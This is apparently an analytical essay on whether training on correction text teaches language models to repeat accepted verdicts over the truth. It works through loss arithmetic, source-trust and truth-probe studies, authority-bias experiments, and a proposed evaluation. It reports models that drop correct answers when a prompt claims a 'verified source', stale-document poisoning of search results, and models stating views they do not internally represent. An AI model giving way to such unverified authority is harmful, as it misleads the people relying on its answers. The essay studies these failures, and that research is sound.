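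Chuai and colleagues attribute most of the disappearances to polarised rating. Once X displayed a note, people who usually agreed with its writer rated it more favourably, and those who usually disagreed rated it less favourably. Both changes were largest for notes that later disappeared. When they reran the algorithm without the ratings these two groups gave after display, those notes' helpfulness scores rose substantially.

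Their explanation is plausible, particularly for notes about politics, but the test can't rule out inaccuracy. A note's opponents may be the people most motivated to find a real mistake in it, and ignoring their ratings would raise the score of an inaccurate note as well as an accurate one. The researchers rated the quality of the websites the notes cited but did not assess whether each note was true.

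### Why the measured rates may mislead

Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 medical practices don't work, and that researchers test 60% of those but only 20% of the ones that do. They would test 60 useless practices and 180 useful ones, so a quarter of the tested practices would be useless, compared with a tenth of all practices. The 24% from the general journals is therefore compatible with a much lower rate in medicine as a whole.

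Mistakes that nobody rechecks, by contrast, make the estimates too low. The Royal Navy's switch from lemons to limes weakened its protection against scurvy, but hardly anyone noticed for years because ships had become faster. A researcher counting reversals during those years would have missed this mistake. Journals can also hide errors by not publishing the trials that would expose them. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of trials with negative results go unreported.

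Well-known cases can't provide a rate either. People remember the advice about trans fat and peanuts because it changed so dramatically. Few people write about corrections that were right the first time and stayed in force, so a list of famous reversals doesn't show how many corrections were made in total. Someone who had read only about famous reversals would expect corrections to fail far more often than they do.

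All of these counts also assume that the newer verdict is right, and in medicine one can estimate how much this matters. A typical large trial has about a 2.5% chance of finding a benefit that doesn't exist, and it misses about one in ten real benefits of the size it was designed to detect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 established practices, of which 800 have a benefit of that size and 200 have none.

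| | Pass the trial | Fail the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 800 practices that work | 720 | 80 |
| 200 practices that don't | 5 | 195 |

The trials would produce 275 failures (27.5%), although only 20% of the practices are useless. Of the 275 resulting corrections, 80 (29%) would be mistaken.

That is much higher than the 5% to 17% that later reviews contradicted, but the figures don't necessarily conflict. The assumption that 80% of the practices work may be too generous. Reviews also often combine a trial with only a few others, so they may miss the same benefit the trial missed or be inconclusive. More than a quarter of the failed trials in the general journals had an inconclusive review. If most established practices work, even good trials will produce a fair number of false corrections.

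### Laudan's argument and Vickers's reply

Philosophers of science have long argued about the more general question of how often accepted theories turn out wrong. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories whose central ideas scientists later rejected, including the theories that heat is a fluid called caloric, that light travels through an ether, and that illness comes from an imbalance of four bodily fluids. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to something real, there were half a dozen whose terms we now think do not. Taken literally, that is a failure rate of 6/7, or 86%. If successful theories failed this often in the past, the success of present ones gives us little reason to believe them.

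Laudan collected examples rather than drawing a sample, so his list has the same problem as a list of famous reversals. Many of the theories on it also date from periods when very few people did science. Ludwig Fahrbach has pointed out that the amount of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years. If it doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of all scientific work is less than 60 years old. Theories from those 60 years don't seem to have collapsed at anything like the earlier rate. Someone who shares Laudan's doubts can reply, with some force, that recent theories have had less time to fail.

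The other difficulty is that most corrections are about much narrower matters than the nature of heat or light. Physicists who gave up caloric could keep their measurements of the heat needed to warm water or melt ice. Biologists could replace much of their theory of how fat affects arteries, and trans fat would still have raised LDL in the Dutch trial. Laudan's argument is a stronger reason to distrust the explanation that accompanies a correction than the observation the correction reports.

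In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers proposes that we can be confident a claim will last if at least 95% of the relevant scientists regard it as established fact and their community is large, international and diverse. He reasons that such a community rarely reaches that much agreement unless the evidence is overwhelming, because scientists have different training and gain a good deal from showing that their colleagues are wrong. He argues that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned.

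The hardest case for Vickers is continental drift, which many geologists dismissed for decades before accepting it in the 1960s. He argues that the opposition never reached his threshold for consensus. This seems right, since the theory always had serious supporters, particularly outside the United States. But nobody surveyed geologists in 1930, and a defender of the criterion can nearly always say afterwards that a failed consensus wasn't solid enough. To test the criterion fairly, someone would have to list the claims that met it at a fixed date, such as 1950, without looking at what happened next.

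A record with no failures would also need to cover many claims to show much. If someone checked 30 independent claims from such a list and none had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% (with 95% confidence). With 300 claims, the upper limit would be about 1%. Recently accepted claims add little evidence because they have had little time to fail.

None of the reversed corrections in nutrition, medicine or politics clearly met Vickers's standard. The WHO denied that COVID-19 was airborne while aerosol specialists were telling it otherwise. Two official reviews cleared trans fat, but some researchers still suspected it was harmful. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised delaying peanuts as a precaution and never claimed that scientists had established the benefit. The dismissal of the hot hand probably comes closest, but only a small group of specialists had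 studied the question and some of them disagreed.

I think Vickers is closer to the truth than Laudan about claims of this kind, but his criterion covers few corrections. Most corrections come from one agency, one trial or one newsroom, often before anyone has surveyed the wider community. Where the community does meet his standard, as it does on smoking causing cancer, separating cases should be very rare. They are much more likely where an institution announces a verdict before scientists reach that level of agreement.

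## Does correction text teach deference? The argument step by step

If about 5% of corrections are wrong, a language model's training text covers some questions on which the truth and the accepted verdict differ. A simple argument says that training on such text teaches the model to give the verdict:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true.
2. On most disputed questions, the truth and the latest verdict agree.
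3. Where they differ, most of the text repeats the verdict.
4. So training doesn't favour the truth as the answer to a disputed question.

The pre-training loss rewards prediction by definition. In post-training, people or other models instead reward answers that seem correct to them, but they too usually judge by accepted opinion.

Truth and verdict probably agree most of the time, but this hasn't been measured. The nearest figures come from medicine, where later reviews contradicted between 5% and 17% of the trials that had overturned an established practice. The argument doesn't depend on the exact rate. If truth and verdict differed more often, a model would gain on more questions by giving the verdict rather than the truth. Their usual agreement matters mainly because it makes deference hard to notice.

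Premise 3, that the text repeats the latest verdict, is the weakest. It fits the 1990s literature on opioids, in which hundreds of articles cited the same short letter as evidence that addiction was rare. But most doctors and journalists who wrote about the CDC's 2025 page on vaccines and autism rejected what it said, and in late 2020 aerosol scientists and the WHO published different answers about how COVID-19 spreads. Authors repeat the verdict they accept, which may come from an agency, most experts or a dissenting group. A model predicts such text best by learning which kind of author gives which answer. The premise is safer if "the verdict" means the one most authors accept, which isn't always the newest official one.

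With that change, the conclusion follows, but it is only about which answer the loss rewards. It doesn't show that the model fails to learn the truth.

### A thousand corrections

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model's training text contains 1,000 corrections, 950 right and 50 wrong. By the training cutoff, authorities have overturned 20 of the wrong ones, and the other 30 still stand. The table compares two models. The verdict model gives a probability of 0.99 to whatever verdict is in force at the cutoff, and the truth model gives 0.99 to the truth. The table shows each model's total loss, in nats, on one further document about each correction, written just before the cutoff by someone who accepts the verdict in force.

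| Corrections | Number | Verdict model | Truth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and still standing | 950 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong and already overturned | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong and still standing | 30 | 0.3 | 138.2 |

The models differ only on the 30 mistaken corrections that still stand. There the truth model gives the accepted verdict a probability of 0.01, so on each document its loss is higher by

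ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.6 nats,

or 138 nats over the 30. The truth model is right about all 1,000 questions and the verdict model about 970, but the training loss ranks them the other way round.

A model can't learn the difference between truth and authority from the 20 known reversals, because in each of them the latest authority is now right. A model that follows the latest authority and a model that tracks the truth give the same 20 answers. A reversal is just another correction, except that the claim being corrected was itself a correction. Collecting 2,000 known reversals instead of 20 would not solve the problem.

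Known reversals do teach a model not to always believe the first authority or decide by counting documents, because a superseded correction often survives in many more copies than its replacement. They also show that authorities make mistakes, so a model could learn to give a standing correction a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.999. But this caution would apply equally to all 980 standing corrections and wouldn't help identify the 30 that are wrong.

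Only a reversal that the model has not yet encountered can separate the two, because until then the latest authority is still wrong.

### What knowing the facts is worth

The best reply to the argument starts from the fact that every document is new to the model once. At some point, training reaches the first announcement that an agency has reversed its correction. A model that has learned only that such corrections usually stand might give the reversal a probability of 0.05. A model that has learned enough about the food or the disease from other documents might give it 0.5. Its loss on the announcement is then lower by

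ln(0.5 / 0.05) = 2.3 nats,

or 46 nats over the 20 reversals. So the loss does reward knowledge that contradicts an authority, provided the authority changes its mind before the cutoff. (Since developers shuffle the documents, a model may also meet the reversal before the correction, and then it has nothing left to foresee.)

Raising the probability of a reversal from 0.05 to 0.5 also increases the model's loss on each document that reaffirms the correction, by ln(0.95 / 0.5), or 0.64 nats. About 72 such false alarms would cancel the whole gain of 46 nats. The 30 corrections that are wrong but still stand count as false alarms here. If the model raised the probability for only the 50 wrong corrections, it would gain 46 nats on the 20 that authorities overturned and lose 19 on the other 30, for a net gain of 27 nats. Identifying the wrong corrections therefore lowers the model's total loss,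 even though authorities never admitted most of the mistakes.

However, the gain may be brief. After training on a few articles about a reversal, the model can predict the next article from memory without understanding the food. But the penalty for contradicting a standing correction recurs in every document that repeats the correction. If each of the 30 corrections appeared in 50 documents, the truth model's disadvantage would grow from 138 nats to about 6,900.

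But a model can avoid the 138-nat penalty and still get the 27-nat reward. The penalty is for predicting the truth where the author repeated the verdict, and the reward is for having learned the truth. A model that has learned the truth can still predict that the author will repeat the verdict, just as a historian of medicine who knows that limes are weak protection against scurvy can predict what a naval doctor would have written in 1900.

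Corrections also contain reasons and data, which usually take up far more of the text than the verdict. Being able to count helps a model predict that the average share of heads in the table of three coin flips is 5/12, but knowing that the 1985 study of the hot hand was wrong doesn't. Similarly, some knowledge of how fats affect the blood might help it predict that trans fat lowers HDL cholesterol, which doesn't follow from the verdict that trans fat is harmful.

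Mistaken corrections also include reasons. A model would best predict Reginald Koettlitz's case against lime juice by learning the theory that tainted meat causes scurvy. So training a model to predict the reasons in a document rewards it for learning how the author thought, whether or not the author was right. This favors true reasoning only if false reasoning is harder to predict.

A model may therefore learn to represent both the facts and the verdict. The loss on correction text doesn't determine which one it outputs when asked a plain question.

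### Learning which sources to trust

Deference requires a model to learn whose statements to accept. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether ordinary training can teach this. They further trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about famous people, replacing the names with random strings. Separate statements linked each string to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra.

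Each of these statements began with one of two meaningless tags that stood in for two sources. Statements with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, so a string they identified as Cleopatra belonged to someone who had been a queen, while statements with the unreliable tag never agreed. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on statements about new people, using both tags but no questions. The model later made more use of the new statements that carried the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded it for doing so.

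The researchers then made the tags less reliable. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it and relied on whether a statement agreed with the answers. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time, the model accepted wrong statements with that tag more readily than correct statements from the unreliable source. This is close to the case of the 950 right and 50 wrong corrections. The deference was excessive here because the training data included several answers about each person, which contradicted the wrong statements. A reader who weighed those answers properly would have rejected those statements, however good the source's record.

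The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. When the researchers asked directly for a person's name, statements with a brand-new tag worked even better than those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. They found some evidence for one mechanism, in which learning a reliable statement changes the parameters in a direction that also improves answers to related questions, but they don't consider the matter settled.

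The bigger difference between this experiment and real corrections is that the experiment counted a source as reliable if it agreed with the other training documents. By that standard, an agency that repeated a widespread mistake would be more reliable than a lone scientist who contradicted it. The researchers warn that common misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way.

Real documents have no such tags, but they offer plenty of other clues to their source. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthful authors share features from which a model can recognise them as a group. In support, they report that training a model on a set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated topics, and that a model's internal activity can be used to predict whether its answer will be truthful before it answers. Recognising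 these shared features could help a model discount rumours. It would help much less with a mistaken official correction, which tends to have the same formal style and references as a sound one.

A model might also favour whatever it learned last. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a model on six sets of facts about people, one after another. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off a model's internal activity, could then tell people in the first set from people in the sixth with about 90% accuracy. Thirty further rounds of training on all six sets mixed reduced this to 63%, still better than chance.

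A model might use this signal to follow the latest verdict, but the experiment doesn't show that a model prefers the newer of two conflicting claims, because the six sets never contradicted each other. The signal also reflects when the model was trained on a text, not when someone wrote it. When the researchers mixed the sets from the beginning, the probe did no better than guessing. The signal would therefore matter most when a developer updates a finished model with new documents, and an old correction included in the update would look recent too.

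### How an internal truth signal can arise

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small model and worked out how it developed an internal signal that separates true contexts from false ones. Each training example had four parts, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality" and "British". The two attributes, here "Paris" and "British", were the usual ones in true examples and random in false ones.

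The model first memorised the usual attribute of each subject. With 99% of the examples true, this took fewer than 1,000 batches of training, while the signal appeared after about 7,500. The signal depends on whether the attribute in the text matches the memorised one. When they match, their contributions to the model's internal state largely cancel, leaving a smaller remainder than when they don't. A standard step called normalisation then rescales the state to a fixed size. Because the remainder is smaller when the text is true, the memorised information about the next subject comes out stronger after rescaling, and the model predicts that subject's usual attribute with more confidence.

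They also calculated how much the signal is worth. If a fraction ρ of the examples are true and there are very many possible attributes, then knowing whether an example is true lowers the loss on its last attribute by

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) nats.

With ρ at 0.99 this is only 0.056 nats, but the model still learned to use the signal. The net gain of 27 nats from knowing which of 1,000 corrections are wrong is 0.027 nats per correction, about half as much, so training can evidently exploit advantages not much larger than that. But every example in the experiment offered the advantage, whereas corrections are a tiny part of the text on which developers train real models. Some false examples were also necessary, because the fully trained version of the model developed no signal when every example was true.

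A real model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, behaved similarly. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of the next sentence a probability about 4.6 times lower than after true ones. The probability tended to rise when the researchers shifted the model's internal activity towards its average for true sentences.

The mechanism detects mismatches between a sentence and the model's memory, so if the model has memorised a popular mistake, the mechanism will flag a true sentence that contradicts it. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods are more structured than their random attributes, and that real facts constrain each other in ways their examples don't. For instance, a person can't be both alive and dead. Such constraints might help a model detect errors in its memory.

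### Correct answers or merely predictable ones

In Krestnikov's main experiment, models trained on contradictory mathematics came to slightly prefer the correct solution when the errors were random, but not when the errors followed one consistent false rule. One explanation is compression, since a model that predicts text well in effect describes it briefly. Correct mathematics follows from a short set of rules, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. On this view, a model prefers correct answers only because they compress well, so it should be just as likely to prefer a mistake that follows from an equally short rule. The first version of the paper claimed evidence for this mechanism, but the current version withdraws the claim after a check of the two experiments meant to support it.

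In one of them, each wrong solution followed a false rule picked at random from a set. With a single false rule, the correct solution beat the wrong one in 47% of comparisons, and with two it won 79%. A model could produce this increase just by copying frequencies, without coming to prefer the truth as errors become less orderly. With two false rules, such a model gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each of the two wrong ones 0.25, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the wrong ones together are just as probable. When Krestnikov added up the probability of all the wrong solutions, the correct solution's share barely changed, from 47.9% with one rule to 47.8% with two.

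The other experiment kept a single false rule but made it longer to describe, by having it use a list of 1, 4, 16 or 64 arbitrary numbers. If models preferred whatever compresses best, the correct solution's share should have risen as the list grew. It was 55.6% with one number and 51.3% with 64.

The share did depend on whether the model could predict which wrong answer would appear. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution had 54% to 57% of the probability when the wrong answer in the corpus was random, and 43% to 45% when a visible digit in the problem determined it. Even then, the correct solution was more probable than the particular wrong answer in the corpus. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false rule or had become less sure of the correct answer.

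Frequency also had a large effect. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, and in 90% of comparisons when 80% did. An accepted but mistaken verdict normally has a similar majority in its favor.

The result partly carried over to ordinary prose. Krestnikov took paragraphs from Wikipedia and consistently replaced each name with another, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals.

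These corpora have no authors, dates or arguments, and nothing else in them contradicts the false rule. The theory that tainted meat causes scurvy was also internally consistent, but it conflicted with other published evidence, so the vitamin theory might be more predictive overall for a model trained on all the published text. Krestnikov leaves that possibility open and makes no claims about commercial models.

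### More than one "truth-like" feature

If a model represents both the facts and the verdict, someone who wants the facts has to find the right representation. In 2022 the AI researcher Collin Burns argued that a capable language model may contain several "truth-like" features. These are internal signals that are consistent in the way truth is, so a signal that marks a statement as true marks its negation as false. One might correspond to what the model's own information implies, and another to what a human would say is true.

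Burns guessed that the models of the time had only the feature for human opinion. He expected models that knew more than people to develop the other one too, or to need only small changes to do so. He also expected there to be few truth-like features, so a researcher who had listed them all would need only a little extra information to pick out the right one.

He proposed asking questions that the model can answer and no human can. On these, the feature for human opinion should be near 50%, while the feature for the model's own belief should show high confidence. This doesn't work directly on a mistaken correction, because people are confident about that too. A researcher could still use questions on which experts have no opinion to identify the feature for the model's belief, then check what it indicates about disputed corrections. That would work only if the model uses the same feature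 for both kinds of question, which researchers can't assume when hundreds of confident articles have been written about the disputed correction.

Critics doubted that only a few features would treat statements and their negations consistently. A network might encode groups of claims, such as those that supporters of one party accept, and many combinations of these groups would also be consistent in this way. Others thought the crucial question was whether it is simpler for the network to report what is true or to use everything it knows to produce the answer with the lowest loss. These two procedures give opposite answers on the 30 mistaken corrections that still stand. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods without human labels to still have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. For corrections, the concern is that the model is simulating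 a well-informed official.

Labelled examples don't remove the difficulty, because somebody has to supply the labels. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which many later studies of truth probes build on, used simple statements, such as the claim that Denver is in Vietnam. It distinguished true statements from statements that are likely to appear in training text. But all its statements were uncontroversial, so it didn't distinguish truth from what is widely believed or what educated people believe. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions for measuring whether models repeat popular falsehoods, aims at literal truth but describes its standard as similar to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia. A probe or model that does well on such labels could be following either the truth or educated opinion.

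There is some evidence that a model can state one verdict while representing another. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to play historical figures such as Darwin. They collected claims that are false today but that each figure would probably have accepted, such as that light travels through an ether. They used a truth probe to measure how the training affected the models' internal treatment of these claims, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

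After training on 300 answers written in character, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 claimed its character's identity 98% of the time. But the old beliefs moved up the scale by only 0.05, and the model defended them only 14% of the time when challenged. More thorough character training raised them by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. So what a model asserts can be fairly separate from what it represents, but less so after more intensive training.

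The probe in this experiment was derived from the same kind of uncontroversial statements as before, so "true" meant true by today's consensus. The model distinguished the accepted view of 1882 from today's. That ability is useful for predicting old documents, but it is different from distinguishing today's view from the facts.

A developer could try to build the distinction in from the start. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes rewriting contested claims in the training data as reports of who asserted them. "COVID-19 is not airborne" would become "the WHO said that COVID-19 is not airborne", which is true whether or not the virus is airborne. The model would then treat the truth of the claim as a separate unknown that might help explain why the WHO said it. Training would no longer push the model to adopt a verdict merely because it appears in the text,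 so the 138 nats would no longer count against the truth.

The model would still have to estimate the unknown correctly, and for that it needs statements known to be true, from which it can learn how truth relates to what people assert. The paper treats it as an assumption, which developers must test, that what the model learns from those statements carries over to areas where truth can't be checked directly. Most disputed corrections fall in those areas. If the known truths all came from uncontroversial subjects, where experts are nearly always right, the model could reasonably infer that whatever experts assert is true.

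## What trained models do, and how to test which target they follow

Training could teach a model both the facts and the accepted verdict, so we have to look at its answers to see which it follows. Several research teams have tested models on verdicts that changed, mostly in medicine. Many of the models did not reliably give even the newest verdict.

### Changed reviews, revised guidelines and retracted papers

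Vladika and colleagues tested eight models, released between August 2023 and January 2025, on the 512 MedChangeQA questions, for which Cochrane reviewers had changed their verdict. They gave each model only the question and asked it to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The share of outdated answers ranged from 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3), which they treat as a sign that the models had memorised old verdicts.

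These percentages alone, though, are weak evidence that a model remembers any of the reviews. With three possible answers, a model that chose at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time, and a model that always answered "not enough information" would give it on 237 of the 512 questions, or 46%.

The models' explanations are better evidence, because they often cited reviews about ten years old. Most of the newer verdicts predate 2023, when the models' training text ended, so the models could have learned them. OLMo 2's training text, which is public, mentions the older reviews more often than the newer ones.

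In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revisions to recommendations in clinical guidelines, a dataset they call ChronoEvo. They gave 14 models each old recommendation together with text from the new guideline, so the models did not have to rely on memory. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct and applied the revision in full. The table shows four of the models, including the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

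| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

Few of these failures came from repeating the old advice. Qwen3-4B did not fully apply the revision in 41.5% of its answers, but it kept outdated content in only 5.9%. More often it left out a detail or condition, such as which patients the advice covers, or misstated the strength of the recommendation. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% but barely changed how often it fully applied the revision. Some of the omissions were harmless, but two clinicians who examined 300 selected answers judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong.

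Models do much worse when they have to identify retracted papers without looking them up. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models, without internet access, on 161 papers that had attracted a lot of public attention and had been retracted before October 2023. Given each paper's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted, GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of the papers, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%.

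The models had learned something about retractions. All three correctly identified the same 14 retracted papers, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance, and they very rarely classified a sound paper as retracted. But their explanations of the retractions were usually wrong. When they classified a paper as not retracted, they often gave the reason that its abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they may not have used what they had learned. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeats a claim that later work had invalidated.

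These models don't reliably follow the latest authority, since a model that did would do well on all of these tests. But their failures don't show that they track the truth either. MedChangeQA and ChronoEvo count an answer as right if it agrees with the newest verdict. If Cochrane had replaced a sound verdict with a mistaken one, a model that kept the sound one would be marked wrong. So would a model that rejected a new guideline for a good reason. Thelwall's question is about what a journal did, which a model could know without knowing whether the paper's findings are true.

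### When the prompt names an authority

Other researchers have tested whether models abandon correct answers when told that an authority endorses a wrong one. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave a wrong answer. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned between 45% and 88% of its previously correct answers.

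In all five models with public parameters, a note worded as a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers, and one citing a "verified source" changed the most. In most of the eight models, the note citing a source was also more persuasive than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added a line saying that someone thought a particular option was correct, and they varied that person's expertise. On a set of medical exam questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54.3% of the time without an endorsement. The table shows how much wrong endorsements lowered its accuracy.

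| Who endorsed the wrong answer | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | 3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | 9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | 35.6 |

The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident. The pattern was less consistent elsewhere. For a few models, even a wrong endorsement raised accuracy, which suggests that their scores without help were unreliable.

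The same effect appears in ordinary requests for information. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models responded when a supposed student asked for study materials about a false statement. The models objected less often when the student said the statement came from a textbook than when the student said it came from a friend. Most of them also objected less often to these requests than when asked directly whether the statement was true. So a model may be able to identify a falsehood and still not object to it.

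Giving way to an authority isn't always a mistake. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and verified sources are right 95% of the time. If such a source contradicts it, the odds that the model was right fall from 9 to 1 to 9/19, a probability of 0.32, and it should change its answer. Correct endorsements from the physician raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 38.1 points. If physicians were right 95% of the time, the model would gain about 34 points on average by listening to them:

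0.95 × 38.1 − 0.05 × 35.6 = 34.4.

This is worrying because the models' only evidence of verification was the word "verified", which anyone can type. Real documents can mislead a model in a similar way. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) shows that when a search supplies outdated medical guidance, a model may abandon an answer it gets right without the search.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about what models learn from correction text. On a trivia question, the truth and the accepted answer are the same, so a model that gives in to the note departs from both. The model is deferring to whichever source is in the prompt, which doesn't show what it would say about a disputed food or disease without one.

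The deference may also come from post-training. Developers want assistants to use the documents and search results that people give them, and training for that could teach a model to trust such text too much. None of these researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with correction text and one without it, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of corrections.

Kumar and Chopra found that deference to sources is partly separate from agreement with users. They located a direction in a model's internal activity associated with each, then removed the directions one at a time. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users by 17. Removing the user direction reduced them by 11 and 42 points, respectively. A developer who trains a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave most of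 its deference to sources in place.

### A test using corrections that still stood

A known reversal can't show whether a model follows the truth or the latest verdict, because the two now agree. The test therefore needs a model trained only on text from before a chosen date, and corrections that authorities still accepted on that date. Half of these corrections should be ones that later turned out to be wrong, and the other half ones that held up.

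For example, training text that ends in 1913 would include doctors' denials that citrus prevents scurvy. It could also include the navy's old hospital records and reports of the 1907 experiments on guinea pigs, if the model's developers had collected them. A researcher would ask the model whether lemon juice prevents scurvy, without naming any authority, and record the probability it gives each answer. The model "doubts" the correction if it gives the original claim a probability above one half.

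Suppose there are 100 corrections of each kind, and the model doubts 40 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. The gap is 30 percentage points. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two percentages gives

standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.057.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 11 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 41 points. A gap that large would be very unlikely if the model didn't distinguish between the two kinds.

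The gap matters more than the amount of doubt, as four imaginary models show.

| Model | Wrong corrections doubted | Right corrections doubted | Gap | Correct judgments out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects every correction | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Doubts 40% at random | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Weighs the evidence, imperfectly | 40 | 10 | 30 | 130 |

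Casting equal doubt on every correction doesn't improve a model's score, because the model wrongly doubts a sound correction for each mistaken one it catches. This matters in practice because some models find fault very readily. Thelwall also asked his three models whether published papers contained "clear errors", and Gemma 3 reported them in 97% to 100% of the papers in each of eight journals. A test that used only flawed papers would have made it look excellent at finding errors.

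Even with a real gap of 30 points, a model can be right less often than if it accepted every correction. For example, if 50 of 1,000 corrections are wrong, a model that doubts 40% of wrong corrections and 10% of right ones would doubt 20 wrong and 95 right. Rejecting all the corrections it doubted would make it right 87.5% of the time, compared with 95% if it accepted everything. Its doubts would still help people choose which corrections to check, because 17% of the doubted corrections would be wrong, compared with 3% of the rest.

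The test also needs many cases. With ten of each kind, which is about what famous examples could supply, the same gap would have a margin of error of 36 points, so the result would be consistent with no gap. An 80% chance of detecting a smaller gap, such as 15% versus 10%, would require about 680 corrections of each kind.

The two groups should be as alike as possible in subject, date, source and tone. If most of the wrong corrections were about diet and most of the right ones were about physics, a model could do well just by giving less weight to all advice about diet. That would be a reasonable strategy, but it wouldn't show that the model had inferred anything about a particular food. For the same reason, each mistake must have been detectable from evidence published before the cutoff, which rules out the AAP's advice in 2000 to delay peanuts.

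A gap of zero could mean that the model is repeating the accepted verdict or that it cannot weigh evidence. To test whether it can, a researcher could invent disputes that no authority has judged, give the model the results of a few trials, and ask which side they favour. If the model did well on these disputes but showed no gap on real corrections, it would more likely be deferring to the accepted verdict.

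The model might also be answering as a writer of its period would, even though it represents the truth internally. Researchers should therefore ask the question in several ways and also examine the model's internal activity. They could remove the source direction that Kumar and Chopra describe and see whether the gap widens.

A more controlled experiment would apply the definition of truth-tracking directly, by changing the facts and the verdict separately. Researchers could invent a food additive and continue training several copies of one model on fictional documents about it. Two copies would read the same official verdict but opposite trial results, and two others would read the same results but opposite verdicts. If the copies' answers changed only with the trial results, the model would be tracking the evidence. However, a few invented documents are a poor imitation of a literature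 in which hundreds of articles repeat a mistake.

### Why the answer key can't come from later opinion

The test requires deciding which of the old corrections were wrong. The easiest way is to look up what experts believe now, but that rewards a model for forecasting expert opinion.

Suppose authorities reversed 100 of the corrections, but 20 of those reversals were mistakes. A model that tracked the truth perfectly would rate only 80 of the 100 as doubtful. It would score lower than a model that had no information about the subjects but could predict every change of official opinion, because that model would rate all 100 as doubtful.

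*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) tests whether AI systems can check scientific claims. It states that the scientific literature "does not constitute ground truth". Studies of the same thing can differ because of their methods, their size or what people knew at the time, so the paper allows a third verdict for inconclusive evidence. An answer key for old corrections should instead leave such cases out, because a model's answer can't be marked right or wrong when nobody has settled the question.

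The cases that remain are those where a proof, a document or a measurement supports the later verdict. The table gives some examples.

| Correction | What shows that it was wrong |
|---|---|
| The 1985 study found no sign of a hot hand | A calculation that anyone can repeat |
| Nobody was starving in the Soviet Union in 1933 | The suppressed census and other Soviet records |
| Citrus does not prevent scurvy | Animal experiments and the isolation of vitamin C |
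| Trans fat is no worse than cis fat | Trials that assigned people's diets |

Each test question has to match what the evidence shows. For the hot hand, a fair question would ask whether the 1985 method was biased. The origin of COVID-19 and the effect of eating eggs don't belong in the test yet.

An answer key based on official verdicts could be badly wrong. For example, if the key were copied from the November 2025 version of the CDC's page on vaccines and autism, a model would lose marks for agreeing with the large studies that found no link.

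The corrections that held up need the same care, since some may have survived only because nobody rechecked them. Suppose that 10 of those 100 were actually wrong, and that the model doubted 40% of them, the same rate as for the other wrong corrections. It would then doubt 13% of the 100 instead of 10%, and the measured gap would shrink from 30 points to 27. Such errors usually make a good model look worse than it is.

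### The available models

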